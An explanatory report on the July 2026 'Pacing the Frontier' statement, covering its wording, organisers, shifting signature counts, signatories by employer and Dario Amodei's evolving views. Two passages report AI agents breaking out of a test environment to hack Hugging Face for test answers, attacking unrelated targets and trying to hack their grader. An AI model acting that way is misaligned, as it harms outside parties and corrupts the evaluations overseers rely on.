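# Who Signed the Pacing the Frontier Letter: Executives, Scientists and Staff at Rival AI Companies

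## The July 2026 statement and the rules for signing it

*Pacing the Frontier* is a short public statement, published on 28 July 2026, in which employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build ways of controlling how fast AI develops. Journalists also call it a letter or a petition. The first day's signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. Below them on the list were engineers, recruiters, salespeople and many people who gave only the name of their employer. The list had 1,134 signatories that evening and kept growing.

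Frontier AI companies build the most capable AI models of the moment, known as frontier models. These companies are rivals, and much of the interest in the statement came from seeing their staff on one list. "The names are the story," a reporter wrote in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). But the significance of a signature depends on what the signatories agreed to and who could sign.

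### What the signatories wrote

The statement consists of two paragraphs and a request. It opens with the claim that AI could help create a "dramatically better future" but is not guaranteed to.

The signatories then write that the leading AI companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". This means AI systems would design, train and improve AI systems, which is what many of the signatories do for a living. AI systems already do some of this work. According to Nolan's Fortune article *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Anthropic published research in June 2026 arguing that Claude was writing the large majority of the code that went into the company's codebase. Writing code is a large part of running a research programme, but somebody still has to decide what is worth trying.

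The signatories fear a feedback loop in which an AI system that can do AI research helps build a better system, which then helps build a better one still, possibly in less time. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, though the signatories do not use the term. They warn of a "real risk" that development might speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and acknowledge that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict.

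Nolan connects the loop to a second problem, misalignment, in which a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. The difference may not show until the system has more freedom to act, so a misaligned system could build its successor before anyone notices the fault. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand control of AI development to a system that isn't clearly aligned.

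The signatories then say that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. One of two obstacles is that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from the standard game theory model of this situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players would both do better if they cooperated, yet each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. If two AI companies would both prefer to slow down together, each still has a reason to carry on, because it would take the lead if its rival slowed down and avoid falling behind if its rival didn't. As a result, neither slows down.

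The Next Web reported a criticism from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." This has some force against a chief executive but none against a recruiter or a junior engineer, and even a chief executive can stop only one company. The economist Christian Catalini raised a harder question by asking why China would wait if the American companies paced themselves. The signatories anticipated this question, since they mention countries as well as companies and ask for an international effort, but they offer no argument that China would join one.

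The other obstacle is that the tools for slowing every company down together do not exist. The signatories say that the world lacks both "technical and governance tools" for this, but they don't name any that it should build. Experts whom Nolan consulted said the companies would need a neutral, government-backed arrangement that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Some of them compared it to nuclear arms control. The technical tools would largely be for verification. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, have pointed out that a second run of a model can reproduce its internal numbers exactly if the developer reports enough about the first. An inspector could in principle use this to rerun a sample of a company's declared work and check whether the declaration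 was true.

The signatories then ask the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means deliberately controlling how fast AI capabilities advance, which could involve slowing down a little or a lot, or stopping for a while.

### An option to slow down, with no call to use it

Signing the statement was a request for the ability to slow AI development later, not for any company to slow down in July 2026. Dean Ball, a signatory and head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for carrying one out.

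Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". That is probably true of many of them, but Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the statement's website that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Gao and Ball signed the same text, which commits them both to wanting the option to slow AI development but doesn't specify when either of them would use it.

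Supporters and critics agree that the wording deliberately leaves room for both. Nate Soares of MIRI went through the text clause by clause and found it decent but far too soft. Soares objected to the opening sentence because some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others at more than 90. If engineers disagreed about a bridge in that way, Soares argued, the bridge would close immediately. Soares also thought that a casual reader would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break into other companies' computers, while many signatories would have human extinction in mind. Soares would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

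Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reprinted these objections in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and accepted several of them. He preferred Soares's version of the clause to the original. He also thought that the word "stop" would have lost many signatories, and that "pace" was a good choice because people could agree to it without agreeing on how bad the danger is or whether the time to act has come. This seems right, but the vaguer wording that attracts more signatories also makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signer believes.

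The two also read the lead-in to the request differently. The signatories say that the new effort would build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Soares read this as a pretence that the companies had matters under control. Mowshowitz read it as a pitch to the White House, which would find it easier to extend an existing policy than to start a new one. Mowshowitz's reading fits the politics of that summer better. The Next Web noted that President Trump's administration had argued that international AI governance would hobble the United States against China. But by Nolan's account, the administration had also spent two months restricting the release of new frontier models, so a request that began with release monitoring at least started from something it was already doing.

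In June, a month before the statement, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, as Pigman (2026) reported for AFP in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. In September, Amodei went further than the July statement and published an essay urging companies to slow down, which White (2026) covered for a professional association of privacy specialists in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

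### The Hugging Face incident

The statement appeared one week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI models had broken into another company's systems. That company, Hugging Face, runs a website that developers use to share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. One was newly released and the other was an unreleased research system. They had left an internal test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked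 startup*. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. The statement does not mention the incident, and Anthropic's June proposal shows that the case for a way to slow down did not depend on it. Still, the signatories were asking for time to keep AI systems under control, and few readers can have missed the connection. Krueger guessed that many of them felt a general unease with many causes.

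### Who could sign, and how

The website describes the signatories as employees of frontier AI companies, so outside professors and retired researchers could not sign. Signing reportedly required proof of employment, such as a company email address.

The organisers applied the terms "employee" and "frontier AI company" loosely. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a plain-text copy of the list on 28 July. Most signatories worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, but the list also includes people from Microsoft and Amazon, and from much smaller companies such as Thinking Machines and Inherent. Ben Buchanan is listed as a consultant to Anthropic, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, is listed under the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to the company. Signatories did not have to be researchers. They included a content producer at Meta and an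 account executive at Anthropic who sells to the public sector.

People could keep their names off the list, in which case their entries read "Anonymous" followed by an employer, with no job title. Proof of employment matters most for these entries, because a reader can look up a named research scientist at Google but has to trust the organisers that an anonymous one works there. A few others appear under a single name, and one, an OpenAI employee with a following on social media, appears under the pseudonym Roon. Roon claimed to have signed with a real name and said the organisers had decided that the pseudonym was "cooler", according to an exchange on thezvi's blog. Roon may have been joking, but if not, the organisers changed at least one entry for effect.

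Signatories could also leave a comment, but few did. An early copy of *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,171 signatories and 76 comments. According to a notice above the comments, commenters write "in a personal capacity" and do not necessarily speak for any company. It makes sense to read the signatures the same way, so a signature from Google's head of AI safety does not mean that Google has taken a position. Anthropic and OpenAI did endorse the statement as companies, each in a separate announcement.

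### Who organised it

Company employees ran the initiative with support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

Guidelight, one of the two groups, works on standards for developing frontier AI safely and on assessments of what companies do in practice, according to *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*, a profile of one of its researchers on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. Guidelight's co-founder Steven Adler used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, according to his Lawfare contributor page, *Steven Adler*.

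Encode describes itself as a small advocacy team and has worked mostly on state law. It formally sponsored California's SB 53, which makes frontier AI companies disclose their safety measures and protects employees who report risks. It also helped pass New York's RAISE Act, which requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and an Illinois law that requires outside audits of their safety practices. It built a coalition against attempts in Congress to block state AI laws. When OpenAI converted to a for-profit structure, Encode filed a court brief and helped lead a campaign to keep the nonprofit in charge.

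Encode says it takes no money from corporations or from executives at top AI companies. Its funders include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on the dangers of advanced AI. The Next Web says every safety letter from a large AI company raises the suspicion that it is cover for commercial interests. Encode's background makes it an odd partner for that purpose, though a company can still gain from rules that its opponents wanted first.

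## Why the signature count was reported as 1,000, 1,134, 1,200 and 1,300

Reported signature counts differ mainly because the statement's website has a live counter and people kept signing after publication on 28 July 2026. A journalist who looked on Tuesday evening saw a smaller number than one who looked on Thursday morning. Many journalists also rounded the number down, and some published a figure that the counter had already passed.

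### Two totals on one website

The statement's text includes the signature count, so anyone who copied the text also copied the count at that time. On 29 July the *Pacing the Frontier* website presented "a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies" and repeated the number below the request to the US government. Mowshowitz's reprint on thezvi that day ended with 1,224 employees. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quoted the same line on 2 August with 1,324.

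The website's code also contained a short, fixed description of the page, which search engines and social networks can show beside a link. On 29 July the description still read "over 1000 employees", although the counter had reached 1,171, so someone who followed a link to the statement could see two different totals, both correct. Some of the articles that put the number at a thousand may have taken it from the description, but journalists could also have got it by rounding the counter down.

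### Signing before and after publication

The letter already had signatures when it went public on 28 July. Bloomberg had already reported that employees were circulating a petition, and Business Report ran that news as a story about staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The list had more than a thousand names on its first public day, so most of those people probably signed while the petition was still private.

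Bloomberg's launch-day total was "more than 1,100". The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the article the next day as *More than 1,100 AI workers call for US to pace tech growth* (2026), which dates the prominent names in it to 28 July. The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards also uses the launch-day total. Its entry, *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that gives the number as "over 1,100".

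The three sources that give an exact figure for that evening all report 1,134. The copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that akrolsmir saved is marked 23:13, The Next Web published at 23:36, and SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) is marked 19:48 in New York, which is 23:48 UTC. The match is a little surprising because the count was rising. The three writers may have looked within a short time of each other, or the organisers may have added people in batches after checking where they worked. akrolsmir knew that the list was unfinished, because a note at the top of the copy directs readers to the website to sign.

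A still lower number, 1,095, also dates from that evening. Andrew Trask used his browser's search function to count the signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the website. Mowshowitz reprinted the result, which has a line labelled "Total", but 1,095 was the count for those three companies, not the whole list.

### Rounded figures and old ones

An exact total from a live counter can be out of date by the time an editor publishes it. "More than 1,100" remains true as the count rises, which is probably why so many outlets preferred a round number.

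Some articles give two different counts. The Next Web put 1,134 in its headline and "more than 1,100" in the line below. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* gives "a thousand workers" under the headline, then cites Bloomberg's "more than 1,100" in its first paragraph. The gap is wider in a story from the German news agency dpa, which The Star also carried, as *More than 1,000 AI workers urge safeguards to slow AI development* (2026). The Star's headline rounds to the nearest thousand, while the body gives 1,171.

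Hadas Gold, writing for CNN, also chose "more than 1,000". ABC7 Los Angeles, a local television station, published her story on 29 July at 16:05 UTC as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The counter had reached at least 1,134 by then. Less than five hours later, Nolan reported "more than 1,200" in Fortune. Most of the apparent increase of 200 came from rounding.

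From 30 July the usual figure was "more than 1,200", which appears in Axios and in the regulatory news service MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) still used it on 2 August, the day Willison reported 1,324. Its timeline misleadingly puts the figure under 28 July, before the list had reached 1,200. Another Axios article (2026), for Seattle-area readers, repeated the figure on 5 August.

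Exact figures could also be out of date when published. The dpa story appeared on 30 July with a total from the day before. Two articles from that same Thursday are the clearest case. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that the website listed 1,293 names in the morning and that the counter was "still climbing". *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026), published at 16:30 by the Moroccan news site Le360, gives 1,273 "at the time of writing". It is much more likely that Le360's writer checked the counter before Notebookcheck did than that twenty people withdrew during the day.

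The table below puts the figures in order of publication. Times are in UTC where the source gives a time zone.

| Date and time (2026) | Figure | Source | Exact or rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | more than 1,100 | Bloomberg, in The Star | Rounded |
| 28 July | over 1,100 | OECD | Rounded |
| 28 July, 21:20 UTC | a thousand; more than 1,100 | Engadget | Both rounded |
| 28 July, 23:13 | 1,134 | Copy of *Pacing the Frontier* | Exact |
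| 28 July, 23:36 | 1,134 | The Next Web | Exact |
| 28 July, 23:48 UTC | 1,134 | SiliconANGLE | Exact |
| 29 July | 1,171 | Website of *Pacing the Frontier* | Exact |
| 29 July | 1,224 | thezvi | Exact |
| 29 July, 16:05 UTC | more than 1,000 | Gold, on ABC7 Los Angeles | Rounded |
| 29 July, 20:52 UTC | more than 1,200 | Nolan | Rounded |
| 30 July, morning | 1,293 | Notebookcheck | Exact |
| 30 July, 16:30 | 1,273 | Le360 | Exact, but already old |
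| 30 July | 1,171 | dpa, in The Star | Exact, but already old |
| 30 July | more than 1,200 | Axios; MLex | Rounded |
| 2 August | 1,324 | Willison | Exact |
| 2 August | more than 1,200 | Axios | Rounded |
| 5 August | more than 1,200 | Axios | Rounded |
| 9 September | more than 1,300 | Fortune (2026) | Rounded |

### How fast the list grew

The total rose by 190 signatories, or about 17 per cent, from 1,134 on the launch list to 1,324 at Willison's reading roughly five days later.

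Of the 190 additions, 159, or about five in six, came within a day and a half of the launch-day counts, at a rate of around a hundred a day. Mowshowitz noted on 29 July that 90 people had signed since somebody worked out the split by employer, and 1,134 plus 90 gives his total of 1,224. The list had gained another 69 by Thursday morning. The remaining 31 came by Sunday, at about ten a day.

The list had therefore nearly levelled off by early August. Fortune's "more than 1,300" in September fits this. If its reporter checked the counter again and saw a number below 1,400, at most 75 more people had signed in the five weeks after Willison's reading. But the reporter may just as well have taken the figure from an older article, in which case it isn't evidence about those weeks.

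The slowdown is weak evidence about opinion inside the companies. A petition that circulates privately reaches many of its most likely supporters before it becomes public, and news coverage fades quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement only after it went live, according to Notebookcheck, so their employees who signed on 30 July already knew that management approved, a public assurance that many people who signed before publication didn't have.

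### Signatories who joined later

The launch list also lacks some people named in later articles. Notebookcheck and Willison both include Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, and Notebookcheck adds Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Neither is among the executives and chief scientists at the top of the launch list, where the website places its best-known signatories. They were also not among the first twenty people on the website when it had 1,171 signatories.

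Mowshowitz did not mention them when he went through the "key figures" when the count was 1,224, and he is unlikely to have left out two people so well known. They probably signed between then and Notebookcheck's reading on Thursday morning. Notebookcheck is not entirely reliable about Sutskever, since it credits him with a comment on software vulnerabilities that Dawn Song of Meta wrote, but Willison also names him as a signatory.

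The range of employers may have widened in the same way. Mowshowitz thought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the one conspicuous absence. A day later, Le360 listed xAI among the signatories' employers. Someone from xAI could have signed late, but Le360 also attributes several recommendations to the statement that it doesn't contain, so its report is weak evidence on its own.

### Which figure to cite

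The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, and the organisers did not close the list at that number. The best exact figure for its eventual size is Willison's 1,324. Both figures need a date, but "more than 1,300" is safe without one.

The breakdown of signatories comes from the launch list, so its percentages have to be calculated from that list's total of 1,134. Anthropic's 533 signatories made up 47 per cent of the launch list. Dividing 533 by the later total of 1,324 gives 40 per cent, which would be right only if nobody at Anthropic had signed after the first day.

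It is also more accurate to write "signatories" than "names", as Notebookcheck did for its count of 1,293, because nearly a quarter of the launch list was anonymous.

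## The signatories by employer, job and anonymity

Almost half of the people on the launch list worked for Anthropic, and 76 per cent worked for either Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Meta are much larger companies, but together they had 253 signatories, fewer than OpenAI alone.

The table uses akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from the evening of 28 July. Later totals came without a full breakdown by employer.

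| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list | Anonymous | Share anonymous | Left a comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 128 | 24% | 22 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 58 | 18% | 15 |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 67 | 35% | 16 |
| Meta | 62 | 5.5% | 11 | 18% | 13 |
| All others | 18 | 1.6% | 3 | 17% | 4 |
| Total | 1,134 | 100% | 267 | 23.5% | 70 |

Three of the 18 "others" are there only because of how the list names their employers. It gives Zaremba's as "OpenAI Foundation", Zhao's as "Meta AI" and Jasjeet Sekhon's as "Google DeepMind", the name of Google's main AI laboratory. Of the other 15, six worked for Thinking Machines, three for Inherent, and one each for Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Imbue, humans& and EleutherAI. Microsoft and Amazon are very large employers, so a single signature from each probably means the petition hardly circulated there.

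### The order of the list

On 29 July the *Pacing the Frontier* website displayed only twenty signatories until a visitor clicked "Show more". Eight came from Anthropic, four from Google, four from OpenAI or its foundation, three from Meta and one from Thinking Machines. Meta therefore had 15 per cent of the visible places but only about 5 per cent of the signatures. The organisers may simply have put the best-known people first, but this made the support look more evenly spread across companies than it was.

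The rest of the named signatories follow the well-known people, and after them come 262 consecutive entries that read "Anonymous". The organisers placed the other five anonymous signatories, who had all left comments, higher up among the named ones.

A signatory's position on the list is only a rough guide to their importance. Tantum Collins, the chief executive of Inherent, is fifth from last among the named signatories, below hundreds of engineers and several recruiters.

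### What the signatories do

Most signatories' jobs are hard to work out from the list. Of the 867 people who gave a name, 383 gave no job and another 262 gave "Member of Technical Staff" or a variant. The 267 anonymous signatories gave no job either. That leaves 222 people, or one in five signatories, with a more informative title.

"Member of Technical Staff" is a common title at Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reveals very little about seniority. Nicholas Joseph has it, and according to his comment he leads pretraining at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model like Claude, when the model learns from a vast amount of text, so Joseph runs one of the most important teams in the company. Most signatories with the title gave it alone, but some added a team, such as robotics, security or mobile apps, and a few added "Manager".

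Seniority is easier to see among Google's signatories because their titles include a rank. A "staff" research scientist ranks above a "senior" one, and "principal" and "distinguished" are higher still. The launch list has at least one person at each of these grades. Anthropic may well have as many signatories of similar standing, but their titles don't show it.

The more informative titles help show whether the signatories were mainly safety researchers. Many signatories work on making AI safe, so it is unsurprising that they asked for more time to do it. They include Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment methods. But the list also has people whose work makes the models more capable. Besides Joseph, there are OpenAI's lead for pretraining systems, a technical lead for its pretraining data, and Boris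 Cherny, the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These people would have to slow their own work if the companies ever agreed to slow down. They had more to lose by signing, so their signatures are better evidence that concern had spread beyond the safety teams. We can't calculate how far it had spread, because most people on the list gave no job.

Other signatories have jobs far from model development. OpenAI's include an in-house lawyer, a labour economist and a manager in user operations. OpenAI and Anthropic both have recruiters on the list, along with several people who gave their job as "GTM" ("go to market"), which covers sales and related work. One of the Meta software engineers on the list works in Reality Labs, the division that makes its virtual reality headsets. One of Google's signatories is a security chief for media and entertainment at Google Cloud, which rents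 out computing power.

The Next Web described the signatories as "the engineers and executives closest to the frontier". This is true of Joseph and the chief scientists, but an account executive does not watch training runs and may know little more about automated AI research than a careful newspaper reader. The signatures of sales staff and recruiters are evidence about the mood inside the companies.

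### Who signed anonymously

Google's signatories withheld their names most often. Sixty-seven of the 191 (35 per cent) were anonymous, compared with 21 per cent of everyone else on the list. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

Google's lack of endorsement is a weak explanation for its staff's higher rate of anonymous signing. They may have felt less safe because Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement and Google did not. But Meta did not endorse it either, and its staff signed anonymously at the same rate as OpenAI's. Anthropic's chief executive signed, yet its staff were more likely than OpenAI's to leave their names off. The endorsements also came too late to reassure anyone who had signed before publication.

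These percentages cover only people who signed. An employee who feared the consequences could choose not to sign, and would then not affect the anonymous share. A low anonymous share might therefore mean that staff felt free to speak, or that the nervous ones never signed.

Meta employees who were nervous about signing may have stayed away. Thirteen of Meta's 62 signatories (21 per cent) left a comment, compared with 5 per cent of those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Signatories who explain themselves in public are probably the most committed, and Meta seems to have had a small group of them. This is a guess from small numbers, as three more anonymous signatures would have brought Meta's anonymous share close to Anthropic's.

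People may also stay anonymous for reasons unrelated to their employer, such as to avoid reporters or online abuse, or to prevent others from taking their view for their team's. Mistral, Imbue and humans& each had one signatory, who was anonymous, perhaps because a lone name stands out, but the only signatories from Microsoft and Amazon gave their names. Nobody can tell which of these reasons mattered most without asking the signatories. The seniority of anonymous signatories is also unknown, so Anthropic's 128 could include some of its managers.

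### What share of each company signed

Andrew Trask, who used a browser search to count the 1,095 signatures from three companies, also divided each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn that day. His results, which thezvi reprinted, were 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for "Google / DeepMind". He got about 4 per cent for the three together.

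Trask's signature counts for the launch list are too high by 13 for Anthropic, 20 for OpenAI and 8 for Google. A browser search counts every appearance of a word on the page. The website shows commenters' employers both in the list and beside their comments, so the search can count those people twice. It also counts any comment that mentions OpenAI. Trask may also have searched later in the evening than akrolsmir, when more people had signed. The error is small either way, since using 533 signatures instead of 546 lowers Anthropic's rate from 9.8 to 9.6 per cent.

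The LinkedIn headcounts are a bigger problem. People write their own LinkedIn profiles, so a company's total can include contractors and former staff who never updated theirs. This hardly matters for Anthropic, whose registration filing listed about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Trask had found 5,567 on LinkedIn two months earlier. By the filing's count, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff were on the launch list.

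The choice of headcount matters a great deal for OpenAI. LinkedIn gave 10,473 employees. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 and planned to grow to about 8,000, so the LinkedIn total exceeded even the company's target. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI*, an organisation chart last updated on 16 July, also put the number at roughly 4,500. That would make OpenAI's rate 7 per cent, more than double Trask's. But a company with such plans has probably grown since March, and the July figure may be out of date. If OpenAI had already reached 8,000, its rate was 4 per cent, so the true rate is probably between 4 and 7 per cent.

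Google's rate is the least reliable, because Trask seems to have divided signatures from all of Google by the staff of DeepMind alone. Google Cloud's security chief, for example, is counted as a signatory but not as one of the 10,219 employees. Only a handful of Google's signatories mentioned DeepMind in their entries, so its staff can't be separated from the rest. DeepMind's headcount is also uncertain. *How many employees work at DeepMind?*, from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, estimates 4,013 for March 2026. That figure is for DeepMind Technologies Ltd., the London company, and may leave out part of Google DeepMind. Dividing all 191 signatures by 4,013 gives just under 5 per cent. DeepMind's real rate should be lower, since some of the 191 work elsewhere in Google and DeepMind may have more staff than the estimate covers. Among all Google employees, the rate would be far below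 1 per cent.

| Company | Trask's figures | Trask's rate | Another headcount | Launch-list rate using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 of 5,567 | 9.8% | 5,300 (EconoTimes) | 10% |
| OpenAI | 350 of 10,473 | 3.3% | 4,500 (Palazzolo) to 8,000 (plan reported by Fortune) | 4% to 7% |
| Google / DeepMind | 199 of 10,219 | 1.9% | 4,013 (Revelio Labs) | Below 5% |

Anthropic's staff signed at the highest rate on all of these figures. The size of its lead over OpenAI is less certain. Anthropic's rate is three times OpenAI's on Trask's numbers, and between 1.4 and 2.4 times OpenAI's on the alternatives. Mowshowitz also concluded from Trask's figures that OpenAI had overtaken DeepMind in size. The two LinkedIn totals differ by less than 3 per cent, and that gap is much too small to rely on because OpenAI's total may be double the real number.

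Trask gave no rate for Meta, and a useful one seems hard to calculate. Its 62 signatories came from Reality Labs and network engineering as well as AI research, so the AI staff alone would be too small a denominator, while dividing by the whole company's staff would give a rate close to zero.

An average also doesn't show who signed. Mowshowitz said that "a lot more than 4%" of the biggest names had signed, and thought the organisers had focused on senior people. The names at the top of the list support his view, though nobody has defined "biggest names" precisely enough to count them.

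These rates do not measure how many employees agreed with the statement, because it is not known how many people the organisers asked or how many refused. If 1,000 people at Anthropic saw the petition before it was published, more than half of them signed it. If all 5,300 saw it, about one in ten did. Some of those who did not sign may have opposed it, agreed with it but disliked signing things, or thought, as Soares did, that it was too soft.

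## Anthropic: Dario Amodei, his co-founders and the company's endorsement

Dario Amodei of Anthropic was the only chief executive on the launch list from the four companies with the most signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were not on it. The only other chief executive listed was Tantum Collins of Inherent, a much smaller company.

*Pacing the Frontier* lists Dario Amodei seventh, below several chief scientists and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, but Fortune and The Next Web both name him first. This makes sense, because a chief executive can set the slower schedule that a chief scientist can only argue for.

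In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls starting out as a biologist and moving into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up the search for treatments. He was vice-president of research at OpenAI before leaving with several colleagues to found Anthropic. In the first part, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He mentions both to explain why he wants AI's benefits soon, which also helps explain why he wants AI development to slow down but not stop.

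### Co-founders and senior staff

Four of Amodei's co-founders signed on the first day. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and Jack Clark is its head of public benefit. Chris Olah leads research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Benjamin Mann gave no title beyond "Co-Founder". The Decoder and Mowshowitz name the same four.

Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, are also usually counted as founders but are not among the 867 names on the launch list. Their absence is only weak evidence of disagreement, since they could have signed in the following days and nothing in the company's endorsement suggests any.

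The senior Anthropic staff who signed include Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than humans until he resigned in 2024, complaining that products had taken priority over safety. Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram before joining Anthropic, also signed, as did Boris Cherny of Claude Code and Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining. Other signatories include Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team, and Jason Clinton, the deputy head of information security.

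### The company's endorsement

Anthropic announced that it supported the petition and noted that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed it. The one reason it gave in the announcement, which Mowshowitz reprinted, was that its own research on recursive self-improvement, published in June, pointed to a need for tools to pace the frontier "so society can prepare".

That is a milder reason than the signatories' fear of losing control of AI systems. Anthropic also makes no promise in the announcement about what it would do once the tools existed.

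The company had already made a promise of that kind. On 4 June 2026 it called for a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier development around the world. A Lawfare article on antitrust law quotes what appears to be the central commitment, that the company expected it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. As the article points out, a market leader was offering to halt work on its most lucrative products.

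The offer requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody can verify that the others have slowed down, which nobody could do in June. The July statement called for the tools to do this, so by signing it Amodei was asking for the conditions under which his company had already said it would act. His signature also meant that Anthropic employees who signed were not defying their management, even though the company formally endorsed the statement only after publication.

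There was also a legal reason to involve the government. Antitrust law restricts agreements in which competitors limit what they produce. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages AI companies from working together on safety, and that a coordinated pause is the hardest case.

### From testing models to slowing them down

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* six days after Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism, but the essay does not propose slowing down. Amodei wanted Congress to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block any that are unsafe. Axios covered the essay on 10 June in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

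This was already a large step for Amodei, as Anthropic had until then mostly supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53. He said nobody had known in 2023 or 2024 exactly which dangers to legislate against, so detailed rules might have produced paperwork and missed the real risks. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, had settled the question.

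Amodei's June proposal would require outside testing of large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model failed, the government could block its release. He added that AI might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures, but he didn't want to get ahead of the evidence.

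In July he signed a request to pace frontier AI development as a whole. Pacing differs from testing, because a regulator could pass every model as safe while the industry kept speeding up. But signing did not commit him to the view that it was time to slow down.

By 12 September he thought it had. Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models, and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident.

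That incident came before the July statement, so it can't by itself explain why he changed his mind. More details emerged on 26 August, when METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation. Amodei cites it for his description of the AI agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

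Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown earlier. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought researchers would have little use for the time, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

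His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its staff, models and training, much as an employee would have. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side can verify what the other is doing.

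The first step is the clearest break with July, when Amodei only asked the government for tools. This time he also had Anthropic start on one of them by itself. He specified that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

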